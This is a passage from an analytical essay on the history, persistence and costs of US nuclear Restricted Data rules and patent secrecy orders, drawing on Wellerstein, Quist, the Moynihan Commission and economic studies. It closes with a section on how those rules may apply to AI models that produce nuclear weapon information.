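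A firmer ruling came from Ohio, where Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the regional appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether the export rules were lawful. It said that courts should weigh national security against free speech, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

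Bernstein returned to court in 2002 to challenge what remained of the controls. The government answered that the controls did not cover what he wanted to do. In July 2003 Patel dismissed his claims because he no longer faced a real threat of enforcement.

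## Why did the secrecy outlast the emergencies?

Some secrets from the 1940s outlasted the emergencies, but the powers that created them have lasted better. Officials have released most nuclear information that has no close connection with weapons or their materials, and they lifted about nine-tenths of the wartime patent secrecy orders in 1945. Congress has not repealed the power to restrict nuclear information or the power to keep inventions secret, however, and both still apply to people who have never worked for the government.

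Historians, officials and critics have offered five explanations. The laws make secrecy the default, so it continues unless someone acts. Officials get into trouble for releasing too much, but hardly anyone notices when they withhold too much. A new threat appeared whenever an old one faded. The people harmed by secrecy cannot see what they are missing, so few complain. Finally, the danger may never have gone away, in which case officials were right to keep the secrets.

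The record best supports two explanations: the law made secrecy the default, and officials risked more blame for releasing information than for withholding it. Continuing danger explains fairly well which nuclear subjects stayed secret, but it does not explain why the law still covers a private citizen's own ideas.

### Wellerstein's account

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science who wrote the main scholarly history of nuclear secrecy (2021), rejects the idea that secrecy follows automatically from the bomb. He argues that people built it piece by piece, under pressure, and kept changing it. In his reply to a roundtable on the book (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*), he divided secrecy into the reasons people give for it, the practices that put it into effect (such as stamps, clearances and fences), and the institutions that standardize and enforce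 those practices.

The reasons for secrecy changed repeatedly. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep German scientists from thinking about chain reactions. During the war officials also wanted to stop Congress from cancelling the project, and to surprise Japan. The arms race with the Soviet Union then became a reason, and later so did the fear that other countries or terrorists would get the bomb. The institutions outlasted each of these reasons, and Wellerstein thinks they are why secrecy is so hard to undo. By the mid-1960s, he writes in *Restricted Data*, it was "so embedded in the fabric of American bureaucracy" that people could hardly imagine an alternative.

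In 1949, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission moved declassification out of the service that distributed its technical reports and into a new Office of the Director of Classification. Quist explains that this was partly because the official who promoted publication might have a conflict of interest in deciding what was safe to publish. The worry was reasonable, but the move meant that publication was no longer part of the job of the people who decided on releases.

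In the archives, Wellerstein often found officials who shared their critics' doubts about secrecy, and he does not blame petty censors for its persistence. These officials risked losing their jobs or going to prison if they broke the rules, and some feared that stricter people would take over their agency.

Wellerstein also thinks that early choices limited later options, and one of those choices may have been close to an accident. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of his book, says the Restricted Data category might never have existed if General Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while senators were drafting the 1946 Act. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), another review, treats Groves's part as credible speculation by Wellerstein, which is the safer reading. Either way, the category has lasted 80 years after a spy scare that lasted months, so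 most of the explanation must lie in what happened afterwards.

### A default that nobody has to renew

Under the 1946 Act, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission had to approve the release of nuclear secrets. Lower officials now make the decision, but the information still stays secret unless someone acts to release it.

The nearest thing to an experiment began in 1995, when President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify records of permanent historical value once they were 25 years old, unless officials took specific steps to keep them secret. This reversed the default for ordinary classified information, and agencies released hundreds of thousands of pages after checking only samples. The order did not cover Restricted Data, which Congress had put under its own statute. The officials, their fear of blame and the threats to the country were much the same for both kinds of information,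 so the main difference was the law. The comparison is imperfect because a weapon design is usually more dangerous than an old diplomatic cable, and the different rules may partly reflect that.

Patent secrecy shows that an end date is not enough to end secrecy. Peacetime secrecy orders expire after a year, but the agency that requested them nearly always renews them, which it can do on its own and without giving the inventor a reason.

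The patent secrecy power also once had an end date. As that date approached, Congress had to hold the 1951 hearing, where patent lawyers defended the one-year limit on secrecy orders. Congress has never had to vote on whether to keep the Restricted Data category, so its critics have never had a similar opportunity to make their case.

### Blame for releasing too much

The best evidence about incentives comes from the largest review of nuclear documents the government attempted during the Cold War. In July 1971, just after newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers, the Atomic Energy Commission set out to make sure it was keeping nothing secret unnecessarily. By the end of 1978, according to Quist, reviewers had gone through about 2.78 million documents and declassified about 1.46 million, or 52 percent.

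In early 1973, about 25 people at Los Alamos reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. A single reviewer could release a document, although the usual rule required two, and some reviewers judged papers outside their own field.

Reviewers mistakenly released some documents, including the weapons reports that the magazine's side found on open shelves during the *Progressive* case. A Senate subcommittee asked for an investigation, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that reviewers had wrongly declassified 6 percent of the documents they released at Los Alamos in 1973. The Department of Energy estimated an error rate of 1 to 3 percent for the whole programme, or about 15,000 to 44,000 documents.

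In response, the Department decided in 1979 to treat all of the released documents, more than 1.4 million, as secret until someone could recheck them. Officials rechecked about 36,000 first and left the rest until a need arose. The Department was still dealing with the backlog in 1993. Quist mentions no similar audit of the 1.3 million documents that reviewers had kept secret, although people working at that speed must also have kept some documents secret by mistake.

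Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later chaired a commission on government secrecy. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of its report, contrasts "risk avoidance", which tries to anticipate every danger, with "risk management", which concentrates on the secrets whose loss would do the most harm. By this distinction, treating 1.4 million documents as secret because of a few tens of thousands of errors was risk avoidance.

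Incentives are only part of the explanation, however. In its study of the ordinary classification system, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, also lists a culture of secrecy as a cause of excessive classification. If officials face similar pressures in the nuclear system, those pressures cannot explain why nuclear secrets have no automatic end date and ordinary ones do, so the difference must come from the law.

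### New threats for old secrets

Fear of the Soviet Union defeated the first serious attempt at reform. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took office hoping to release more information and let the public debate atomic policy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and in February 1950 the commission learned that Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was a Soviet spy. Around the same time, parts of the secret debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb leaked.

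These events made reform politically impossible, but they gave little reason to keep information from the American public. The Soviet test ended the monopoly that secrecy was meant to protect, and Fuchs was an insider who already had access to the secrets. Groves later admitted to Congress that his wartime controls had been better at keeping information from the press, the allies and legislators than at catching spies.

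The level of secrecy also depended on more than the threat. The government opened up most of its nuclear technology in the middle of the Cold War because it wanted private companies to build reactors. According to Quist, in a review that ended in February 1956, scientists and engineers declassified 10,916 of 30,773 secret reports and lowered the classification of another 8,574. In 1957, reviewers declassified 9,076 of 18,677.

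In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy estimated how much it had released in each field:

| Field | Share released | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | about 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | about 50% | 1993 |

These shares must be rough, since nobody can count all the facts the law covers. But their order is believable, because officials first opened the fields that scientists and companies wanted and released information about weapons and enrichment much more slowly.

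New threats affected how long a secret stayed useful. A secret kept from the Soviet Union lost most of its value once Soviet scientists had solved the same problem. But a small country or terrorist group that wants a first bomb would probably benefit most from the simplest early designs. Officials who reviewed the Department's policy in the 1990s therefore concluded that technology could be obsolete by American standards and still deserve secrecy.

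By that reasoning, a weapon design from 1945 may never become safe to publish. Senator McMahon's committee had expected the protection that secrecy gave to weaken day by day as other countries caught up, but some country or group will always be behind. This is a serious argument for keeping bomb designs secret, but a much weaker one for patent secrecy orders, which also cover inventions that adversaries have long since matched.

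### Harm that people could not see

Secrecy is harder to oppose than most government rules because people cannot see what the rules cover. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission (formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy) described secrecy as a form of regulation. It pointed out that Americans complain about excessive regulation in other areas but cannot know how much secrecy there is or what it contains.

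Nuclear secrecy sometimes worked this way even when the information had no military value. Quist reports that in 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials kept documents about wartime radiation experiments on people secret for reasons that included public relations, possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". People who did not know the documents existed could not campaign for their release. Roebke notes that doctors had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, and that the commission also played down radiation's harm to Pacific Islanders.

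Congress also had trouble getting the information it needed. In 1951, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained in a secret meeting that the Secretary of Defense had refused to tell them about the nuclear stockpile, although they had a legal right to the information. The committee was partly responsible for its own ignorance, because in 1947 it had refused to accept any classified information.

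People were better able to overcome secrecy when they knew what they were missing and could win support. Reactor companies knew which reports they wanted, could get clearances and had the government's support. Davida and Nicolai, inventors whose cryptography work came under secrecy orders in 1978, complained publicly and were free of the orders within months. Most inventors under secrecy orders are worse off, because they know exactly what they have lost but cannot show it to anyone who might support them.

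Exposure did not end the secrecy. In the 1990s the government admitted that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests, and it released records of the radiation experiments. Wilson concludes that revelations like these did little to disrupt the nuclear system. In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein describes something similar in recent arguments over the president's control of nuclear weapons. Even experts said they did not know enough to judge the risk, but he did not notice anyone using this as an argument for less secrecy, which people had simply accepted.

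### Was the danger still there?

Perhaps nuclear secrecy lasted because nuclear weapons stayed dangerous. According to Quist, by the end of 1972 the only atomic programmes with much secret information were weapons, the separation of certain isotopes, and warship reactors. A careful official concerned only with danger might well have chosen the same programmes for secrecy.

But officials did not always base secrecy on danger. A guide that took effect in January 1960 declassified nearly all information about isolating and handling plutonium so that the power industry could use it. Quist points out that the same technology can separate plutonium for bombs, and he counts the releases on fuel reprocessing among the most significant for countries that want nuclear weapons. To meet industry's needs, the government released some information that could help make a bomb, while it kept the radiation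 experiments secret to avoid embarrassment.

Wellerstein thinks most people would find the great majority of remaining nuclear secrets "impossibly banal". He has never had a security clearance, so he is judging mainly from what the government has released. He also says that after many years of study he does not know whether nuclear secrecy works. That uncertainty would justify keeping detailed bomb designs secret, since a mistake could do enormous harm. But it is a much weaker reason to keep a rule that makes a private person's discovery secret before anyone has looked at it. In the 1990s, reviewers inside the Department of Energy twice recommended changing that rule.

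### What became of the reforms

For the 1980 congressional inquiry, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on three days between February and August, and the committee published its report on 22 December. That Congress ended less than two weeks later, so any change to the law had to wait for a new one. No later Congress has made the changes to secrecy orders that the committee suggested. Between the second and third hearings, however, the Patent Office started naming the agency behind each order, which it could do without a vote in Congress. The timing suggests that the inquiry helped.

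Ten years later, the Department of Energy itself began to question the nuclear rules. A working group started in 1990 recommended keeping the Restricted Data category but removing privately generated information from it. The larger effort began under Hazel O'Leary, whom President Clinton appointed Secretary of Energy in 1993. On 7 December of that year she announced what the Department called the largest declassification in its history, and further releases in 1994, 1996 and 1997.

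Steven Aftergood, who wrote a newsletter on government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, described the results in *Nuclear Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2021). O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields, the size of the stockpiles of weapons plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the secret research on one approach to fusion energy. A *Washington Times* columnist compared the first announcement, made on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, to the Japanese attack, so officials considering a large release could expect similar blame.

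O'Leary also ordered the first broad review of nuclear classification policy since Tolman's committee in 1945. About 50 people took part, and the Department asked for public comments. The final report, published in October 1997, recommended that Congress abolish the born-secret rule and let the Secretary of Energy decide what counts as Restricted Data. It also recommended abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category and giving the Department the power to make declassified information secret again.

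Congress did not adopt the first two proposals. The closest it has come to the reviewers' proposals is a later change to section 142, which lets the Department return some information to Restricted Data. This power is narrower than the one the reviewers wanted, and it makes the rules tighter. In 2001 the Department classified parts of the SILEX enrichment process, using the power over private information that its own reviewers had wanted to limit.

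Aftergood concludes that "it matters who is in charge", and that reformers should try harder to get the right person appointed than to rewrite regulations. He was marginally involved in O'Leary's programme and admires it, but his evidence is good. She released information under the same law that her predecessors had used to withhold it. But the next official has the same freedom, and Aftergood says that O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her.

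They could not take back what she had released, but they slowed further releases. The Department had published a list of its declassification decisions in 1994 and updated it each year. The last public edition is dated January 2001, and Quist reports that the Department has kept later ones for official use only.

Congress had already made old records harder to release. In 1998 some senators complained that agencies hurrying to meet Clinton's deadline for declassifying old records were releasing nuclear secrets by mistake. A law signed that October required officials to check historical records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. In 1999 the Department of Energy checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released and confirmed the problem, finding nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them, or about 1.6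 percent.

Later audits were more reassuring. The Department found 654 wrongly released documents among about 184 million pages at the National Archives. Even at 100 pages each, they would make up fewer than one page in 2,500. The first batch may have been worse because officials started with the riskiest files. Congress had good reason to order checks on those files, but it made page-by-page review the default for old records, so nuclear secrecy also slowed the release of ordinary secrets.

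The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan panel that studied classification across the government, reported unanimously in March 1997. Its main argument, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), was that officials can protect secrets better if there are fewer of them. It found that leaks were "almost routine" and that people inside and outside the government did not trust the system.

The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to put classification on a "firm statutory base" instead of leaving it to executive orders, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system* (1997). Congress never passed such a law. Tom Blanton, who runs a private research group that seeks the release of government records, told Congress that the law had been the commission's first recommendation and that most of its proposals had never been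 carried out (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, 2016).

A House committee's investigation of Chinese espionage soon competed with the commission for attention and gave politicians a reason to worry about too little secrecy. Nuclear secrecy was also harder to change than ordinary secrecy because it already had a statutory base. Clinton could put a 25-year limit on ordinary secrets by executive order, but only Congress could end the born-secret rule. The law the commission proposed would therefore have helped only if Congress had written limits into it, such as end dates or a duty to weigh the public interest. Without them, it could have made ordinary secrecy as permanent as nuclear secrecy.

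### Why the 1945 release was different

The mass release of wartime patent secrecy orders in November 1945 shows that these obstacles can be overcome. Officials reversed the default, so that every order ended unless an agency had asked in time to keep it. Nobody had to prove that a particular invention was harmless, and no single official would take the blame for a mistake, because the defence agencies had agreed to the plan together.

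It also helped that most of the inventions had commercial uses, so their owners wanted to sell them. The War Production Board, which gave up its orders on all but two subjects, was a temporary agency about to close and had no future programme to protect. The orders that survived were generally those that a permanent military agency was willing to request. Their survival depended partly on how dangerous the inventions were judged to be and partly on whether there was still an agency to make the request.

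The Army released much of its other wartime research in a similar way. In July 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had run most of that research outside the atomic project, recommended that the Army and Navy release whole fields of research at once, with exceptions for sensitive projects. The Army agreed in November. The Navy and the Manhattan Project preferred to decide on each report separately.

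Tolman's committee had considered how nuclear secrecy might end. According to Quist, it sorted information into three classes. Officials could release the first immediately. The second included basic science and peaceful technology that was also relevant to making or using bombs, and the committee thought its release should depend on how likely war was. The third was mainly military and would have to wait for "a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare". The committee therefore tied secrecy to the emergency, but it did not say who should decide whether the threat had fallen, or when to check.

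The 1945 patent release had a deadline, the main thing the nuclear plan lacked. But it ended only the existing secrecy orders, and the power to issue new ones remained. Within a year the number in force was rising again.

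## What did the secrecy achieve, and what did it cost?

The best evidence that secrecy worked comes from 1940, before either law existed, when American scientists held back a measurement that their German rivals had got wrong. The benefits of postwar secrecy are harder to establish, because countries that did not build a bomb usually lacked the material for one or had decided against it. The costs are easier to find. Economists have measured some of the costs of patent secrecy, and for nuclear secrecy most of the evidence comes from documents that officials released decades later.

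### The graphite measurement of 1940

Most early reactor designs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium atoms. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. In 1940 American scientists found that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, and they withheld the result from publication. Quist calls their paper probably the most important of those that scientists voluntarily held back. The American reactor programme went on to use graphite very successfully.

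German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, but never obtained enough for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

Secrecy could not stop German physicists from measuring carbon, but it left their mistake uncorrected. That is probably the most a government can hope for when the secret is a fact of nature. But the uncorrected mistake does not show that secrecy prevented a German bomb. Even if German scientists had seen the American figure, they would have had to trust it over their own, obtain graphite pure enough to use, and turn a working reactor into a weapon before May 1945. The United States, with far greater resources, took more than two and a half years to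 go from its first reactor to its first plutonium bomb.

The case is also better evidence for voluntary restraint than for secrecy laws. Szilard's first attempt to organize a ban on publication failed in 1939, partly because it was hard to communicate with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. An American law could not have bound Joliot either. In April 1940 an admiral attending a government committee on uranium suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. That June the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, and journals were to print them later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit for being first.

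Scientists also withheld a paper by the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner on making plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Quist suggests that the paper might have pointed German scientists to an easier route to a bomb. The benefit here is harder to judge, because a physicist could reach Turner's idea by theory alone, whereas someone who has mismeasured carbon needs a better measurement to find the error. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of work that draws lessons from nuclear history.

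### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The difference is some evidence that secrecy worked, but other explanations fit it at least as well.

The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group in Washington, published a 1960s estimate by the Livermore weapons laboratory of what a small country would need. To produce 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would have to build a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants for about $60 million. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including 100 tons of uranium and the salaries of several hundred people. Plutonium was the largest expense of the project. A reactor is much harder to hide than a set of drawings, and Roebke reports Wellerstein's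 finding that policymakers slowly realized materials were easier to control than information.

Political choice mattered too. Japan and Germany built large nuclear industries and did not build weapons, although their engineers could have learned how.

Secrecy is hard to separate from control of materials, however, because Restricted Data covers how to produce nuclear material as well as how to design weapons. Secrecy about uranium enrichment may slow a country at the most difficult step. The low number of nuclear states is therefore some evidence that secrecy about enrichment limited the spread of weapons, but much weaker evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design did. Nobody can test either claim properly, since every country that faced American secrecy also had to obtain the material.

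### Spies

Wartime secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Harry Truman had looked into rumours of the project as a senator, but he did not learn about the bomb until 12 days after he became president. Soviet spies had already told Joseph Stalin more than Truman knew, Roebke writes.

Secrecy was useful despite Soviet espionage. Because of it, the Soviet Union needed spies to get the information, and countries with no agents inside the Manhattan Project did not get it. The project employed about half a million people over the course of the war, yet its first weapon surprised Japan. But the Soviet Union was the country that worried American officials most after 1945, and the secrecy that Congress made permanent in 1946 covered some information that the Soviets already had.

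### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the government tested how much protection secrecy still gave. American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", their name for whichever country would get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates who were not weapons designers, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden, who was not a weapons designer either, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

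The rules required a weapon with an explosion large enough to matter militarily. Even a few such weapons had to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". The physicists could use the laboratory's computers for their calculations and get unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the laboratory wanted to avoid giving anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

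The physicists chose a plutonium implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, because it offered more room for development and was a more interesting problem. They said they could have finished much sooner with a uranium gun design like the Hiroshima bomb's, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than interesting physics.

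The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, and they staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. Fulton's *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo, describes the team as three young physicists working part-time. Their total effort came to about three person-years.

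Frank told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. The report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the parts. The physicists considered the design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

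This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept a capable team from designing a basic bomb. It is weaker evidence about whether a country could build one, because nobody had to make the plutonium, shape it or assemble the weapon. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because much of the necessary skill comes from practice and from working with experienced people. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

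Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment therefore tested secrecy after the large releases of the 1950s, and it cannot show whether the stricter secrecy of 1946 would have stopped them. The physicists also listed possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in published work. Government reviewers have blacked out the list, so outsiders cannot tell how much the leaks helped.

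The design came from public sources, but it was born secret, and the physicists had received clearances to work on it. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications they used, and it has a reasonable argument for doing so, since the list would save another team much of the search. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the deletions. It accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection, but considers access to fissile material the greater barrier to building a weapon.

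### Gross's study of wartime patent secrecy

Patent secrecy is easier to study than nuclear secrecy, because the government lifted thousands of orders on one day in 1945 and the inventions became public. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used agency records to identify 8,475 applications under wartime secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the likely total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents because the 1945 release did not cover them.

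Gross studied firms and other patent owners that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. He compared those that had a large share of their wartime applications in the field under secrecy orders with those that had a small share. The table shows the estimated drop in a firm's likelihood of patenting in the same field after the war, relative to the early 1930s, if all of its wartime applications there became secret rather than almost none. For a firm with half its applications under orders, the estimated drop is half as large.

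| Firms (change in percentage points) | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without wartime government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With such contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

Small firms and firms without a government customer clearly moved away from the fields in which officials had made their work secret, and stayed away for years after the orders ended. The estimates for contractors and for firms with 20 or more patents are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Gross cannot tell whether the small firms and those without a government customer stopped inventing in these fields or only stopped applying for patents. He thinks they did less research, because a switch from patents to trade secrets should have been more common among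 large firms.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly. The evidence covers only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

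Gross measured the effect on later inventors by counting citations, the references in a patent to earlier related patents. He compared secret patents with patents from the same year and field that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. Most secrecy orders ended in 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Among patents from firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than open ones ever to be cited. Secret patents filed in 1945 were more likely than open ones to be cited, a change of about 13 points from 1940.

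This comparison is useful because officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple count would make secrecy seem to help an invention. But Gross found no citation gap among contractors or in the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so the main harm was probably delay. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross accepts that the effect on total invention may have been limited.

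He also found evidence that secrecy worked. He took 1,143 new words (strictly, word stems) from the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, and tracked how often they appeared in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. VoxEU, which published his summary, gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

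The jump is good evidence that wartime secrecy as a whole kept technical language out of print. It is weaker evidence for secrecy orders in particular, because the government also lifted other wartime restrictions in 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have put "fission" into books even without a change in patent policy. Books and patents also cannot show what foreign governments knew, since Soviet spies did not publish what they found.

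### Patent secrecy since the 1951 Act

Wartime results may not apply in peacetime. A second study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), looked at inventions from 1982 to 2000 whose secrecy orders had since ended. Other patents cannot cite an invention while it is secret, so the study used the older public patents that the secret applications had cited. If secrecy blocks a line of research, fewer later inventors should build on those older patents.

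The main sample had 505 of these older patents, each cited by an application that remained secret for more than three years. The comparison group had 1,244 older patents cited by similar applications that had not been secret. The two groups matched in technical field, application year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order.

During the secrecy, the patents in the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations each. The economists call this a 41 percent reduction, based on the whole sample's average of 3.31. Against the comparison group's average of 3.72, it is 36 percent. A statistical model better suited to counts gave 29 percent. All three are large effects, and the gap was still there five years after the secret inventions became public.

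The economists found that orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, which makes sense because the Patent Office usually took about two years to examine an application and published nothing before then. The drop also appeared in fields that had received no secrecy orders and among inventors who did not work for the Defense Department, which makes it less likely that inventors were continuing the same research without seeking patents. The effect was strongest more than 1,000 kilometres from the original patent's owner and undetectable within 500 kilometres, so nearby inventors may have learned about the invention in other ways.

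But the sample includes only orders that ended, after about four years on average. Agencies now lift fewer than one in a hundred orders each year, and the study does not cover inventions that remain secret. The economists also counted only citations by American patents, so they measured harm to American invention and cannot show whether secrecy slowed anyone abroad. They interpret the drop in citations as a sign that the Act does hide technology. That is plausible, but a law can hide technology from American engineers without hiding it from a foreign intelligence service.

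Supporters of patent secrecy can reply that it now does little harm in total. Gross counts 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000, compared with roughly one in 25 during the war. Most orders also fall on government inventors and contractors, for whom he found no clear harm. The objection to secrecy is stronger for private inventors, who resemble the small firms that lost most in his study.

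Secrecy orders would discourage research more if the government used them more widely. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on a proposal from Congress to allow secrecy orders on economically important inventions. Companies and patent lawyers replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research. In August 1945, several agencies had similarly worried that peacetime secrecy would drive invention underground. Wartime firms also complained about the risk to their foreign patent rights. National Cash Register, for example, could have lost its British rights unless it pursued an application that an American order forbade it to disclose.

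### What it cost scientists and the nuclear industry

Secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project. Quist says that compartmentalisation caused a significant delay at least once. It also allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The secretary of the civilian committee that had introduced it later thought such rigid compartmentalisation unnecessary. But he also thought it had probably made the armed forces more willing to share their secrets with the scientists, and the project could not have gone far without that trust.

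After the war, secrecy damaged people's careers. Everyone who worked at a national laboratory had to pass an FBI background check, even if their work was not secret, and so did students with federal grants. Roebke reports that the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years. Many left-wing physicists lost their jobs or clearances. Officials had good reason to check people with access to weapons secrets, because Klaus Fuchs had used such access to spy for the Soviet Union, but that did not justify checking students who had no secrets to give away.

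Secrecy hurt the nuclear industry most clearly by delaying its access to reactor technology, though the delay was limited. Companies had no regular route to Restricted Data until 1954, and the Department of Energy estimates that the government did not finish releasing information on civilian nuclear power until 1959. The four companies that gave up centrifuge research lost that work altogether, and nobody can know what they would have built. Officials had a stronger case for secrecy about centrifuges, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs.

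Secrecy may have harmed diplomacy as well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, list excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the plan faded. They argue that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. Others blame the plan's terms, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. If that explanation is right, more openness would probably not have saved the plan.

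### What the public could not know

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. Roebke thinks they would never have funded an untested weapon based on nuclear physics if they had known. The wartime argument for secrecy was strong, since a public debate would have told Germany and Japan what the United States was building. After the war the bomb was no longer a surprise, but officials still refused to tell Congress's atomic energy committee how many bombs the country had.

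The worst cases concern people's health. The Atomic Energy Commission hid records of the plutonium injections and played down the harm that radiation and nuclear waste did to Native Americans in the Southwest and to Pacific Islanders. This secrecy made it harder for people to avoid exposure, seek treatment or claim compensation, and it protected the officials responsible from public criticism, though it did not cause the injections or the contamination.

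Defenders of the secrecy can point out that fallout from a hydrogen bomb test can reveal how the bomb works, so some information about contamination had military value. But foreign governments could collect fallout themselves once it had drifted around the world, while islanders without laboratories depended on what American officials told them. The commission also hid some of the radiation experiments for reasons unrelated to weapons.

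Today's rules forbid officials from using the Restricted Data label for such reasons, which is an improvement. But an outsider who suspects a violation usually cannot see the document, so the public still depends on officials to report their own mistakes.

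## What secrecy does the US government already apply to AI?

No US law makes AI research secret because of its subject, although some people want one modeled on nuclear secrecy law. Private companies do most of the leading research and can generally choose whether to publish it. But the Atomic Energy Act can apply to what an AI model writes, and in June 2026 the government used export controls to take two models out of service. Since August it has also had a framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, and it refuses to publish the framework's text.

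### Models that produce Restricted Data

A language model answers questions using patterns learned from a huge amount of text. It can combine facts that no single page contains, much as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who the author is, so it also covers a weapon design produced by a model.

Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a developer whose model gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. They see a high chance of liability even if the model learned only from public sources. This relies too heavily on the *Progressive* case, which produced only a preliminary injunction, but the government could act before any court settled the question. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena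 a developer to examine a model's answers, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

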